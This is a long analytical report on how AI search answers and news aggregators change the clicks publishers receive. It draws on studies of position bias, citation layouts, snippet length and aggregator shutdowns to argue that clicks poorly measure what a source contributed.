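ChatGPT also sends visitors to different sites than Google does. Ad-supported websites receive a smaller share of referrals from ChatGPT than from Google, by 27.5 percentage points, while reference, academic and technical sites receive larger shares. Even if ChatGPT sent enough visitors to replace every lost click, many of them would go to different publishers than the ones that lost clicks.

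### Are the remaining clicks better?

Google counters that total traffic to websites has been stable and that the clicks it now sends are more valuable. PPC Land reports that Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said AI Overviews bring "higher-quality clicks" from readers who stay longer and are more ready to buy. Her colleague Nick Fox said that from Google's point of view "the web is thriving".

Total traffic could be stable even if each search with an Overview produces fewer clicks, provided that people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches, and any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. Over the two weeks, on searches that brought up an Overview, people made about 16 clicks each to outside sites when they could see it and about 23.5 when they could not.

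But two weeks may be too short for people to change their habits. AI answers might also have brought Google new users, or kept some who would have gone to ChatGPT. An experiment that hides Overviews from a few hundred people can't measure that. Google could test its claim by using its logs to publish the number of clicks to outside sites over time, separately for searches with and without an Overview.

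The claim about quality is easier to test. If Overviews mainly removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should look better than the visits people made with Overviews hidden. Agarwal and Sen measured whether people pressed the back button to return to Google, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they spent on the page. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups, which suggests that the visits Overviews prevented were as good as those that remained.

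This answers one version of Google's claim. If Reid meant only that people who click a citation inside an Overview are unusually interested, she could still be right. Citations brought about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data, so even if those clicks were much better than the rest, the average would hardly change. The researchers also did not measure purchases or subscriptions, which matter more to many publishers than time on the page. Under either version, a publisher that lost 40% of its clicks would be as well off as before only if each remaining click brought in about two-thirds more money.

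### The same page with fewer clicks

By the April figures, a page that ranks first among the ordinary results for 10,000 searches would receive about 2,300 clicks if Google showed no Overview and about 1,200 if an Overview appeared above it. Under a fixed price per click, its income would fall by almost half, although the page is the same and may be more useful to readers when there is an Overview, since Google can draw on it to write the answer.

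Dividing a fixed pool of money in proportion to clicks would remove some of this unfairness. The top result received about 38% of all clicks to outside sites whether the Overview was visible (0.12 of 0.32 clicks per search) or hidden (0.23 of 0.60). If every search had an Overview at the top, a publisher's share of the pool might hardly change.

Paying by click is a problem when only some searches show an AI Overview. Without Overviews, a page explaining a medical condition and a page reviewing hotels might each get 2,300 clicks from 10,000 searches. If Google puts an Overview above the medical page but not the hotel reviews, the medical page's share of their combined clicks falls from 50% to 34%. If publishers were paid by their share of clicks, money would move to the hotel publisher from the medical publisher, even though Google can use the medical publisher's material in its answer and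 doesn't use the hotel reviews.

Publishers can do little about this. Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to leave Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search, but the Overview stays on the page and draws on other sources. Liu estimates that more than 99.5% of the sites she could track had not left after a week. Sites that stay also depend on whether Google chooses to cite them. On a fixed set of searches where Amazon ranked in the top ten, Overviews cited it 60% of the time shortly before that date, 25% in the week after, and 37% in November. Reddit went from 51% to 43% and back to 52%. Liu attributes the dip to a change in how Google picked its sources, since similar sites moved together. A site can earn clicks from a citation only while Google displays it, so a change like this would alter the site's payments even if its pages stayed the same.

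## How much does placement change what people click?

When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, the first three ordinary results gained the most clicks. That doesn't show how many clicks a high position adds by itself, because Google tries to put the best pages first. People may click the top result because it suits them, because they see it first, or both. Position bias is the part of a link's clicks that comes from its placement rather than its content, and ordinary click counts don't separate the two.

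To separate the effect of placement from a page's appeal, someone has to move the links. Suppose page A comes first and gets 30 clicks, while page B comes second and gets 10. If the search engine swaps them and A still gets 30 and B still gets 10, placement made no difference. If B now gets 30 and A gets 10, placement explains the whole difference. A mixed result is more likely, say 20 clicks for A and 15 for B. Those numbers fit if readers find A twice as attractive as B and first place multiplies a page's clicks by 1.5.

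Under click-based payment, A would earn 75% of the money when it came first and 57% when it came second. It would earn 67% if attractiveness alone set its share.

### Swapping and reversing Google's results

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), took place at Cornell University. Students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York, while a device tracked their eyes. In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's normal results, and the researchers got usable eye data from 29 of them.

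In the second phase, software between the browser and Google changed the order of the results for some students. Of the 16 with usable eye-tracking data, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page (usually ten results) in reverse. None of them suspected that the results had been manipulated.

Separate judges compared the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two links.

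| Link that the judges preferred | Student clicked only the first link | Student clicked only the second link |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

Students chose the link that judges rated better 34 times out of 36 when it was on top, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was in second place. When the judges saw no difference between the links, the first one got 20 of the 24 clicks.

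A longer account of the experiment, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), finds the bias statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.003 in each). But the test treats each results page as independent evidence, and only about a dozen students produced the pages, so one student who habitually clicked the top link could account for several entries in the table. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is very uncertain.

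The reversed results show that content matters too. The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order. If students had clicked the same results wherever they appeared, the average would have moved to about 8.3, since reversing ten results puts the first one tenth, the second ninth, and so on. The actual shift was about a quarter as large. Students also clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80, and judges rated the results they chose slightly worse. Some weak results therefore got clicks that would have gone to better ones in the normal order.

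Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues likewise found in *In Google we trust* that college students strongly favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. The paper uses the same three result orders as Joachims and colleagues, and most of its authors also worked on that study. It probably describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski independently repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. In the normal order, the top result received about 80% of first clicks. The same result received about 55% when it appeared second and about 50% when it appeared last. Moving it from the top of the page to the bottom therefore reduced its first clicks by roughly three-eighths, a smaller drop than the Cornell results might suggest. Schultheiß and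 colleagues concluded that relevance influenced clicks more than position did.

Several features of the study probably help explain why relevance affected clicks more than position did. Most of the students were studying library and information management or a similar subject. Half the tasks asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of a Hamburg zoo, which is easy to recognise anywhere on a list. The students also rated the relevance of each snippet themselves after finishing the task, and they may have rated a snippet highly because they had clicked it.

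Finding the right page further down also took effort. Students who saw the reversed order spent 38 seconds looking at each results page, compared with 17 seconds in the normal order. Laboratory volunteers may be willing to make that effort, but someone searching at home might take the first tolerable result or give up.

### Not looking and trusting the order

A link low on the page may lose clicks because readers never see it, or because they see it but assume the search engine ranked it low for a good reason. Eye tracking can help tell these causes apart because it records what people looked at before they clicked.

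Lower results evidently lose many of their clicks because people don't look at them. When students in the first phase of the Cornell study clicked the top result, they had already looked at the third result 30% of the time, the fifth 9% of the time and the sixth 4% of the time. Attention also dropped after about the sixth result, where students usually had to scroll. Below that point, rank made less difference to how much attention a result got.

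Whether something is visible without scrolling still matters on pages with an AI Overview. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, showed 36 people simulated Google pages with an Overview above ten ordinary results. About 44% of each page was visible without scrolling, and people spent about 80% of their looking time on that part. They glanced at the rest far less often, though each glance lasted about as long. Clicks on the ordinary results still closely followed rank, but the researchers did not shuffle the results, so better pages near the top may explain some of the pattern.

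The evidence that people trust the ranking comes mainly from the top two results. Joachims and colleagues found that students looked at both about equally often but clicked the first far more. The argument is that if students saw both links, inattention can't explain the difference, so they must have trusted Google's order.

Another figure from the same experiment weakens this argument. Students had looked at the second result before clicking the top one in only 57% of cases. The eye tracker missed some glances, since it recorded no look at the top result in about 9% of the clicks on it. Even allowing for that, more than a third of the clicks on the top result probably came from students who had not yet looked at the second. They may have looked at it after returning from the page they had opened. Part of the top result's advantage could therefore come from people clicking the first result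 that seems good enough.

In 2005 the researchers concluded that users had substantial trust in the search engine. They were more cautious in their 2007 article, where they concluded only that position influenced clicks and conjectured that trust was the reason.

In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) varied where the page people needed appeared among the search results. When it was low on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially if they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website. They also tended to try the top results even when these looked less relevant, which suggests some trust in the ranking. Both causes are probably real, but the studies are too small to show how much each contributes.

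### Hotels, adverts and research papers

Researchers have studied larger groups of people using lists in random or nearly random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) uses data from the travel site Expedia, which showed some visitors hotels in random order. For those visitors, Expedia's judgement of what people wanted did not determine which hotels were near the top, so it could not explain the clicks those hotels received.

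Visitors were more likely to click on hotels near the top. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its rank didn't affect whether they booked it. Ursu estimated that one position was worth $1.92 on average, less than earlier researchers had found without random rankings. Their estimates may have been higher because they counted some of the appeal of better hotels as an effect of placement.

A click on a source in an AI answer, like a click on a hotel, is an inspection rather than a purchase, because the reader hasn't yet seen the page. Placement therefore affects the step that click-based payment counts. What readers do after opening the page, such as subscribing, may depend less on where they found the link, although they can't subscribe if they never open it.

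Ursu also disagrees with Joachims and colleagues about why position affects clicks. Her evidence suggests that a high position makes a hotel easier to find but doesn't change what people think of it. The different settings may explain the disagreement. A hotel's price, photograph and star rating let visitors judge it for themselves, while someone reading a two-line snippet has more reason to rely on Google's ranking.

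Search advertisers bid for their positions and may bid more when they expect many clicks, so comparing clicks at high and low positions would be misleading. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, compared cases in which an advertiser had only just won a higher position with cases in which it had only just missed one. Which position the advertiser gets in such close cases is almost random. They found that position affected clicks, and that it mattered more for smaller advertisers. If the same is true of AI answers, a little-known website would lose more from a poor placement than a famous newspaper would.

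Even experts favour the first item on a list. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a weekly list of new economics papers, in effectively random order, to more than 23,000 subscribers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that people were about 30% more likely to view and download the first paper, and that other researchers were about 30% more likely to cite it over the next two years. The last paper also did better than the papers just above it. The result is striking because these readers are trained to judge such papers and the list is short.

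The website arXiv, where physicists post their papers, announced new papers each day in the order in which they were submitted. Some authors timed their submissions to get the top spot, often for papers that would have done well anyway. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional effects on citation and readership in arXiv*, found that astrophysics papers in first position had 82% more early downloads than papers lower down, while those that seemed to have got there by accident had 53% more. The second figure is the better estimate of the effect of placement, and the first overstates it by about half.

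### The Google Shopping case

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 after finding that it had given its own shopping-comparison service a prominent place on results pages while demoting rival services. Its case relied partly on evidence that websites lose most of their visitors when they rank lower.

According to the Commission, the ten ordinary results on the first page generally received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top one received about 35%. The first result on the second page received about 1%. These shares alone can't show how much placement matters, because Google puts the results it rates lower on the second page. The Commission therefore also cited evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. It said the effects were even stronger on phones, where fewer results fit on the screen.

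The halving is the most useful of these figures for setting payments because it compares the same result in two positions. It is also a larger effect than the 30% advantage in the NBER email. Google users have reason to stop at the top because they often want only one page, may trust the ranking, and need to make an effort to reach the next result. An economist scanning a weekly email may want several papers or none.

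### Where AI answers put their sources

AI answers don't have one standard place for links. In July 2025, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* compared nine chat assistants and found that all of them put references in the text. Six also used a sidebar, five used a list at the bottom of the answer, and two used an area at the top.

Google's AI Overviews have links in the text and in a separate panel. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found an average of 5.8 pages linked in the text and 7.2 in the panel. Every page linked in the text was also in the panel, which gave it two chances of a click, while the remaining pages, almost a fifth of the total, had one.

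Some sources are hidden until the reader presses a button. The desktop Overviews in Pew's study hid all but three, and Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone might show none until the reader expanded the answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that medical Overviews with citations had 8.5 sources on average, so the 2025 desktop layout would have hidden five or six of them. Google has changed the design since then, but any layout with such a button sharply divides the sources readers see immediately from those they have to open.

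Two randomised experiments have tested different layouts. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with an AI assistant. Each person used one of four designs, all with the same kind of information about each source. The averages below are per person, and a hover means moving the pointer over a source, whether or not the person clicked it.

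| Layout | Hovers | Clicks | Clicks per 100 citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers in the text, with a full list behind a button | 24 | 4.5 | 17 |
| Markers in the text, with a preview on hovering | 23 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Full list below each answer | 36 | 2.2 | 9 |
| Sidebar, with each source beside the text that cites it | 41 | 2.6 | 10 |

Layout alone changed the number of clicks by a factor of almost four. People clicked most when details about the sources were hidden, probably because they had to click to find out what a source was, whereas a preview could satisfy them without a visit. The sidebar attracted the most hovers but far fewer clicks than the hidden list, so clicks were a poor measure of how much attention the sources received.

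In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, people also clicked most with the hidden list and least with the hover previews. Total clicks were higher in the later experiment, partly because its participants had to cite at least four sources to finish. Few people who ask an AI a question have to do that, so the differences between layouts are more informative than the totals.

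If an AI company paid sources a fixed price per click, a redesign like this could multiply or shrink its bill even though the sources contributed the same material. If the company instead divided a fixed pool among sources by their clicks, each source's position within the layout would matter more.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that shuffles the citations within an AI answer and counts the clicks on each. Researchers who write about citation position instead borrow from research on ordinary search. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), for example, cites work by Joachims and others as a guide to how a citation's position may affect readers.

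Data from real products can't settle how much placement changes clicks. In OpenAI's confidential report, citations at the foot of ChatGPT's answers had much higher click rates than links in the main answer, but placement may not explain the difference. The readers who saw those citations may have been unusually interested in sources, and ChatGPT may have shown the citations for different kinds of question.

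Position bias is hard to measure in citations, as it is in search results, because the first source may also have contributed the most to the answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examined answers from DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao, two Chinese AI assistants. The answers listed 10.5 sources on average, of which about 6.9 were cited in the text. The first source accounted for about a quarter of all citations in the text. Sources that appeared earlier also tended to cover more of the answer's paragraphs (a modest correlation of about −0.30 between position and coverage), so extra clicks on the first source wouldn't all be due to position bias.

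Placement might also matter before the reader sees anything, if a language model is more likely to cite pages at the top of its search results. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tested this by swapping pairs of pages in the lists of five results that an AI system received. In an exploratory analysis, pages were cited 16 percentage points more often when they were first than when lower down. But the effects were close to zero in a new set of 56 pairs. For now, there is better evidence that people favour the top of a list than that AI models are more likely to cite pages placed there.

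Some findings from search research should carry over to AI answers. People can't click a source they haven't seen, and a reader who has finished the answer has less reason to look through a list of links than someone choosing a search result. Inattention may therefore matter more in AI answers than in ordinary search.

How much readers trust the order is harder to predict. Citations in the text usually follow the order of the sentences they support, so the first one isn't necessarily the source the system would rank highest. Readers may understand this and ignore the order. In a side panel, however, the same sources look much like search results, and readers may treat the top one as a recommendation.

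The size of the position effect varies from one setting to another. If an answer has five equally useful sources and the only bias is a 30% advantage for the first, as in the NBER email, the first source would receive 24.5% of the clicks and each of the others 18.9%. Many publishers might tolerate that difference. If moving from first to third place instead halved a source's clicks, as the Commission reported for Google's results, the first source would earn twice as much as an equally useful source in third place.

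The effect of placement also depends on whether the same sources keep getting the best places. If the order varied at random from one answer to the next, a publisher with thousands of citations would be first about as often as its rivals, and the advantage of being first would largely even out. A small site with 50 citations a month could still get worse places than average by chance. If the software regularly put certain publishers first, their advantage would grow with the number of answers.

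## What do clicks on news reveal about readers and reporting?

A company that links to an article decides where to put the link and how much of the article to show beside it. News aggregators, which are websites and apps that gather stories from many publishers, usually show a headline and a snippet (a short extract), often with a picture. Readers who want the rest click through to the publisher's site. Publishers have fought aggregators over this practice since at least 2006, when a group of Belgian newspapers sued Google. They complain that many readers stop at the snippet. Aggregators reply that their links bring readers who would never have found the article. Both can be right, and the evidence from these disputes helps explain what clicks on the sources of an AI answer measure.

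### Longer snippets, fewer clicks

The closest precedent for an AI answer is a 2012 experiment on Newscron, a Swiss news aggregator app. *Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments* (Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened when the app varied how much of each article it displayed. iPhone readers first chose a story from a list. The app then showed them a headline, the opening of the article and usually a picture, above a button that led to the full text on the newspaper's site.

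For two weeks, the app chose the snippet's length at random each time it displayed an article. One person might see 98 characters of a report and another person 343 characters (roughly 50 words) of the same report. The experiment included 2,057 people. The table covers the 21,261 occasions when a story had only one article, so that no rival article could affect the choice.

| Length of snippet (characters) | Displays that led to a click | Average time before deciding |
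|---|---|---|
| 98 | 71.7% | 7.2 seconds |
| 147 | 66.5% | 9.1 seconds |
| 196 | 62.1% | 11.0 seconds |
| 245 | 59.0% | 12.3 seconds |
| 294 | 55.4% | 13.7 seconds |
| 343 | 54.9% | 14.7 seconds |

These rates are far higher than any for AI answers because the readers had already picked the story. The important result is that clicks fell by almost a quarter between the shortest snippet and the longest, although the articles were the same. Readers also took twice as long to decide, so they were evidently reading the extra text, and some of them learned enough from it that they didn't click.

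Dellarocas and colleagues had expected very short snippets to do badly too, since readers might not know what an article was about. They tested this on Newscron's iPad version, where the main article on a page sometimes appeared with only a headline and a picture. Readers clicked on it 4.7% of the time in that form, compared with 3.8% with the longest snippet. (The rates are lower because each iPad page showed several articles.) Readers could apparently decide from the headline whether they were interested.

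Pictures also reduced clicks. The iPad app randomly showed or hid the picture beside a second article on each page. Readers opened that article 2.0% of the time with the picture and 3.0% without it. The picture is part of what the article offers, so readers who have already seen it have less reason to click.

At a fixed price per click, showing the longest snippet of the newspaper's text in the app instead of the shortest would have cut the newspaper's earnings by 23%.

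The same thing should happen with AI answers, but the Newscron experiment can't show how strong the effect would be. An AI answer should satisfy more readers than a snippet that breaks off after a few lines, because it is complete, usually longer, and can combine the useful parts of several articles. On the other hand, Newscron's readers were browsing, and somebody who asks an AI a question may never have wanted an article. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which Overviews cut clicks by about 40%, is a much better guide to the size of the loss. The Newscron experiment adds evidence about why clicks fall, because it changed only the amount of information displayed.

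Stories about technology, entertainment, sport, lifestyle and culture also got more clicks than international, local or business news. Dellarocas and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that people want to know that an international or business event has happened but don't need the details. If they are right, a foreign correspondent's report could inform many people through its snippet and still earn less than a film review that informed far fewer.

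### Several articles, one click

Many stories on Newscron had more than one article, usually from different newspapers. Readers opened at least one article 62% of the time when a story had one, 73% when it had two, 61% when it had three and 54% when it had four or more. A second article perhaps gave readers another chance to find one they liked. With four or more, they may have learned most of the story from the snippets. The researchers did not randomise the number of articles, but the pattern remained after they accounted for the story's age.

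In 95% of the sessions where a story had several articles and the reader opened at least one, the reader opened only one. Newscron could therefore learn from a click which article someone preferred, or noticed first, but almost nothing about the value of the others. If readers of AI answers behave the same way, an answer that draws on six articles will usually produce one click at most, and the other five sources will look as though they contributed nothing.

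Competition also reversed the effects of snippets and pictures. An article with a longer snippet than its rivals had about 30% better odds of being chosen. A picture improved the odds roughly eightfold, about as much as moving from second place to first. The picture result is less certain because the iPhone app did not assign pictures at random, and the articles that had them may already have been more appealing.

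So a longer snippet can take clicks from a rival while reducing the story's total clicks. Each newspaper would want the aggregator to show more of its own article and less of everyone else's, but if the aggregator showed more of every article, all the newspapers could lose clicks.

### Google News closes in Spain

The Newscron experiment involved people who were already using an aggregator, so it can't show what they would have read without one. Events in Spain in December 2014 provided a test. A new law required aggregators to pay publishers for links with extracts, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google said its news service carried no advertising and could not afford to pay, and it closed the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December.

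Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used the browsing records of people in Spain who had agreed to share them with Microsoft. They paired 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who had not, choosing pairs who read similar amounts and kinds of news *after* Google News closed in Spain. Both groups then had the same ways of finding news, so two people who read alike probably had similar tastes. If they had read differently before the closure, Google News was the likely cause.

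While the service existed, its users read about 20% more news than their partners, counting Google's own pages, and about 10% more on publishers' sites. The table breaks down the second figure. The differences are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small. (The largest, 44.6 log points, is a gain of about 56%.)

| Extra page views among Google News users | All pages | Articles | Home pages |
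|---|---|---|---|
| All publishers | +9.6 | +28.8 | −8.5 |
| 20 largest publishers | +2.2 | +20.1 | −13.7 |
| Smaller publishers | +26.3 | +44.6 | +4.6 |

Google News both created and replaced visits to news sites. People who used it opened many more articles, but they visited the large newspapers' home pages less because Google's page served the same purpose. For the 20 largest publishers, the two effects cancelled out, leaving an overall difference of 2.2 points that could easily be due to chance. Smaller publishers gained article visits without a detectable loss of home-page visits.

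Athey and colleagues note that newspapers earn much more from advertising on their home pages than on their articles, so the largest publishers may have lost money to Google News even though their traffic was about the same. That would help explain why they had campaigned for the law.

The results also show that some clicks from an aggregator replace visits that readers would have made anyway. Before the closure, clicks on Google News accounted for 24% of its users' news reading, but those users went directly to publishers' sites about 17 log points less than their partners did. Counting every click as an extra visit would therefore have overstated how many readers Google News brought to publishers.

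The visits that Google News created were largely to stories that readers would have struggled to find without it. When it closed, people read almost 70% less breaking news on subjects that their usual newspapers covered poorly. Their reading of older news on well-covered subjects fell by less than 20%. Clicks in this case contained some information about contribution, because readers used the aggregator to find what their regular sources lacked.

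In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2020) studied outlets instead of readers. They found that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14% after the closure, and by more at smaller sites. They also found signs that advertising revenue fell.

Calzada and Gil measured visits by everyone, whereas the 10% fall found by Athey and colleagues applies only to people who had used Google News. The two estimates therefore agree less closely than Athey and colleagues suggest when they describe an earlier version of Calzada and Gil's, 11%, as almost identical to their own. Unless Google News users did nearly all the reading, a 10% fall among them would have reduced the outlets' total visits by much less than 10%.

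Part of the difference may come from the comparison with other countries. In their 2016 draft, Calzada and Gil measured the fall in Spain against traffic to French newspapers. Their estimate dropped from about 20% to 11% once they allowed for a different long-term trend in France, where the *Charlie Hebdo* attack had also caused a surge in visits in January 2015. Both studies found that the closure reduced reading and hurt small publishers most. Those findings are fairly secure, but the size of the loss is less certain.

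The two studies disagree about direct visits. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users went straight to publishers' sites more often after the closure, while Calzada and Gil's 2016 draft reports that direct visits to Spanish outlets fell by 14%. Calzada and Gil had no daily counts of direct visits, so they multiplied each site's daily visits by that month's share of direct visits. These shares hardly changed, so their estimate for direct visits was bound to resemble the one for total visits. Athey and colleagues' records of individual readers are better evidence.

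Google News differs from AI answers because it listed articles, and readers usually had to open one to learn much. It generated extra clicks by helping readers discover articles. An AI answer can also introduce readers to an obscure site, but they have less need to visit it. Overviews, unlike Google News, do seem to take more visits from publishers than they create, though people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment still clicked through from some searches with an Overview. Mobius, who worked on the Spanish study, and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that generative search eliminates the traffic that intermediaries send to publishers.

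### Associated Press stories disappear

An intermediary can also use one publisher's work to create visits for another. The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency owned by newspapers and broadcasters that use its reports. Under a contract with the AP, Google News displayed whole AP articles on its own pages. When the contract was about to expire in December 2009, Google stopped adding new AP articles for about seven weeks. Yahoo! News kept carrying AP articles throughout.

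*Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) examined which websites people went to immediately after visiting Google News or Yahoo! News. When Google removed the AP's articles, the odds that a Google News user went next to a news site, rather than some other kind of site, fell by 28% relative to Yahoo! News. When the AP's stories were fully back in October 2010, the odds had almost doubled. If the AP's articles had been satisfying readers, visits to other news sites should have risen when Google removed them.

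Chiou and Tucker conclude that the AP's reports led people to look for more. Their example is an AP story about the economic depression in Michigan, shown near links to the *Detroit News* and the *Lansing State Journal*. Both papers are AP members and typically expand on its reports, so a reader could learn the outline from the AP and then open a local paper for the rest. Consistent with this, local sites and well-known national ones lost more than other news sites.

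The 28% figure is rather uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and researchers usually require 5%. It is also a change in odds, not a count of lost visits. The evidence for the recovery is statistically stronger, but ten months had passed by then, and Google may have given the returning stories better positions. AP stories often appeared at the top of the page, so removing them may have changed the layout as well as the information.

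If the result is right, it is a problem for click-based payment. The AP's articles would have led readers to click on the *Detroit News* and other papers, while the AP received no clicks because readers had its full text on Google's page. Paying by the click would have sent all the money to the newspapers. Something similar could happen in an AI answer if one source supplies the facts that make readers curious and another has the link they open.

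The study is less useful for predicting how many people will click on the sources of an AI answer. An AP article gave one agency's account of an event, and other newspapers could add plenty to it. An AI answer can draw on both the agency and the local paper, so a reader may have nothing left to look for. Zhang and colleagues' finding that Reddit's extra comments faded after Google launched AI Mode suggests that curious readers may also ask the AI another question.

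### Shorter snippets in Germany

A 2013 law allowed German publishers to charge aggregators that displayed more than a headline and a brief extract. VG Media, a consortium of more than 200 publishers, demanded payment. Google refused, and asked publishers for permission to use longer extracts for free. Google News stayed open in Germany, but for two weeks from 23 October 2014 it showed only short extracts, without pictures, from publishers that did not agree.

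Axel Springer, one of the largest members, gave in on 5 November. Its chief executive said that traffic had fallen by nearly 40%, and traffic from Google News by almost 80%. Calzada and Gil estimated that total visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by only 8%, and they found no significant effect across all the outlets that had held out. Their independent estimate deserves more weight because the chief executive was in a public fight with Google. But it covers only ten of the company's sites over two weeks, when news about Ebola was also changing what people read.

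This is consistent with the Newscron experiment. Shorter snippets brought more clicks there, but an article with a shorter snippet than its competitors was less likely to be chosen. Axel Springer was at the same disadvantage because its rivals kept their longer extracts and pictures. A publisher might do well if Google showed less of every newspaper, but badly if Google showed less of that publisher alone.

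The law also led several smaller aggregators to drop some newspapers. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) used traffic data on 140 local German news sites to compare those that disappeared from these aggregators with those that remained. Larger sites and those covering a broader range of subjects suffered more from removal. For a site of average size, being 10% larger meant losing about 18,000 more visits a month.

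The opposite happened in Spain, where small publishers lost most. Meyer and colleagues argue that an aggregator makes newspapers compete for attention on the same page, and that readers tend to pick names they recognise. A small paper may gain some readers from its larger rivals but lose more of its own to them. This would make the aggregator worth more to a well-known paper than to a small one.

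The two results are compatible because the events were different. When Google News closed in Spain, every publisher lost the service at once, and readers lost its help in finding unfamiliar sites. In Germany, some newspapers left while their competitors stayed. The German sample also included only local outlets, so its "large" papers might have counted as small in the Spanish study.

A publisher that now opts out of AI Overviews is in a position more like the German one, because the Overview stays and cites another source. The publisher could lose the clicks from its citation without getting back the readers who are satisfied by the answer. Meyer and colleagues' theory would predict that familiar names also attract more clicks within AI answers. If so, a little-known site could supply the best information and still receive a small share of the payments. No study of aggregators has tested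 that directly, and an AI answer may display a source's name less prominently than a news page does.

Familiarity with a newspaper can also affect visits over a longer period. The 2016 draft by Calzada and Gil describes earlier research on the French edition of Google News, which added links to local newspapers for people who entered their postcode. Clicks from Google News to local outlets rose by 13%, and visits that didn't come through Google News rose by 5%. People had apparently discovered a newspaper through Google News and later returned on their own. The effect later faded, according to Dellarocas and colleagues, and Athey and her co-authors have since said that they are redoing the French analysis. But if an AI answer introduces someone to a publication in the same way, the answer's click count won't include the later visits.

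### Who gets the readers of an original story?

Even when people click on a news story, they may open a copy. Reporting a story can take weeks, while another newsroom can rewrite it in minutes. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud used plagiarism-detection software to trace every article that 84 French news outlets published online in 2013. Calzada and Gil, summarising an early draft of that study, say about half of the information these outlets produced was copied and pasted. Mobius and colleagues, citing the version published in 2020, say that copies appear almost instantly and that original reporting earns too little as a result.

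The way aggregators arrange stories can make this worse. Newscron listed the newest article first, and the odds that readers chose the top article were about eight times the odds for the second. Suppose one newspaper breaks a story and another publishes a similar version an hour later. The later version would appear on top and, by those odds, receive about eight of every nine clicks. These odds probably overstate the effect of position, because Dellarocas and colleagues did not shuffle the articles and some readers may have wanted the latest version, but a newspaper that copied a story could still benefit from publishing later.

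Reputation partly protects the outlet that first reports a story. Cagé and colleagues found that readers somewhat favour that outlet, and their early draft also reported that outlets which produced more content attracted more visits. A newspaper known for breaking news can therefore earn back some of the cost of reporting through its audience. Clicks would at least partly reflect this advantage, so we can't assume they reward copying and reporting equally.

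A newspaper's reputation depends on readers knowing where their news comes from. Athey and colleagues worry that if people ignore publishers' names on Google News, large newspapers will have less reason to maintain their standards. The concern is stronger for AI answers, because a reader can absorb the facts without visiting any newspaper or noticing the names in the citations. There may also be many possible sources to cite. In Mobius and colleagues' data on a heavily covered war, each cited news fact had appeared in 22 publications on average. If the answer cites a later report, a reader who would have preferred the original has no link to it, and the newspaper that did the reporting gets neither the visit nor the payment.

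## Why is a click a poor measure of what a source contributed?

Suppose four people ask an AI about the ferry strike, and none of them opens the local paper's list of cancelled sailings. The first is on a phone that hides the sources behind a button, so she never sees the link. The second learns from the answer that his 9:15 sailing is off, which is all he wanted to know. The third gets an answer about last year's strike and types a new question. The fourth wants more detail but doesn't want to work out which of six links has it.

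The AI company's records show a link and no click for all four readers. But the local paper's reporting was as useful to the first two as it would have been if they had clicked. Only the third got nothing from the paper, yet a company that pays by the click treats all four as if they had got nothing.

### Leaving satisfied

Search engines had this problem long before AI answers. By 2009 they displayed weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the results page, yet their engineers generally still counted a search without a click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that many of these searches had succeeded because the results page had already answered the question. They called leaving without a click in such cases "good abandonment".

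Three Google researchers drew 3,600 searches from the company's logs for autumn 2008, all of which had led to no click or further search within 24 hours. They read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the person's need on its own. They judged that it could for "1 USD in GBP" but not for "free ringtones".

| Country | Phone searches that could be good abandonment | PC searches that could be good abandonment |
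|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, because they include doubtful cases and assume a perfect page. When the researchers looked at the pages Google actually returned, they judged that the user had clearly or possibly got the answer in about 70% of the phone cases and 56% of the PC cases.

The researchers had to guess what people wanted, and they give an example of how a guess can be wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the initials of a university that was playing. Under their rules, this counted as a search for the university's website, which a results page can't replace. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he left as soon as he saw the name.

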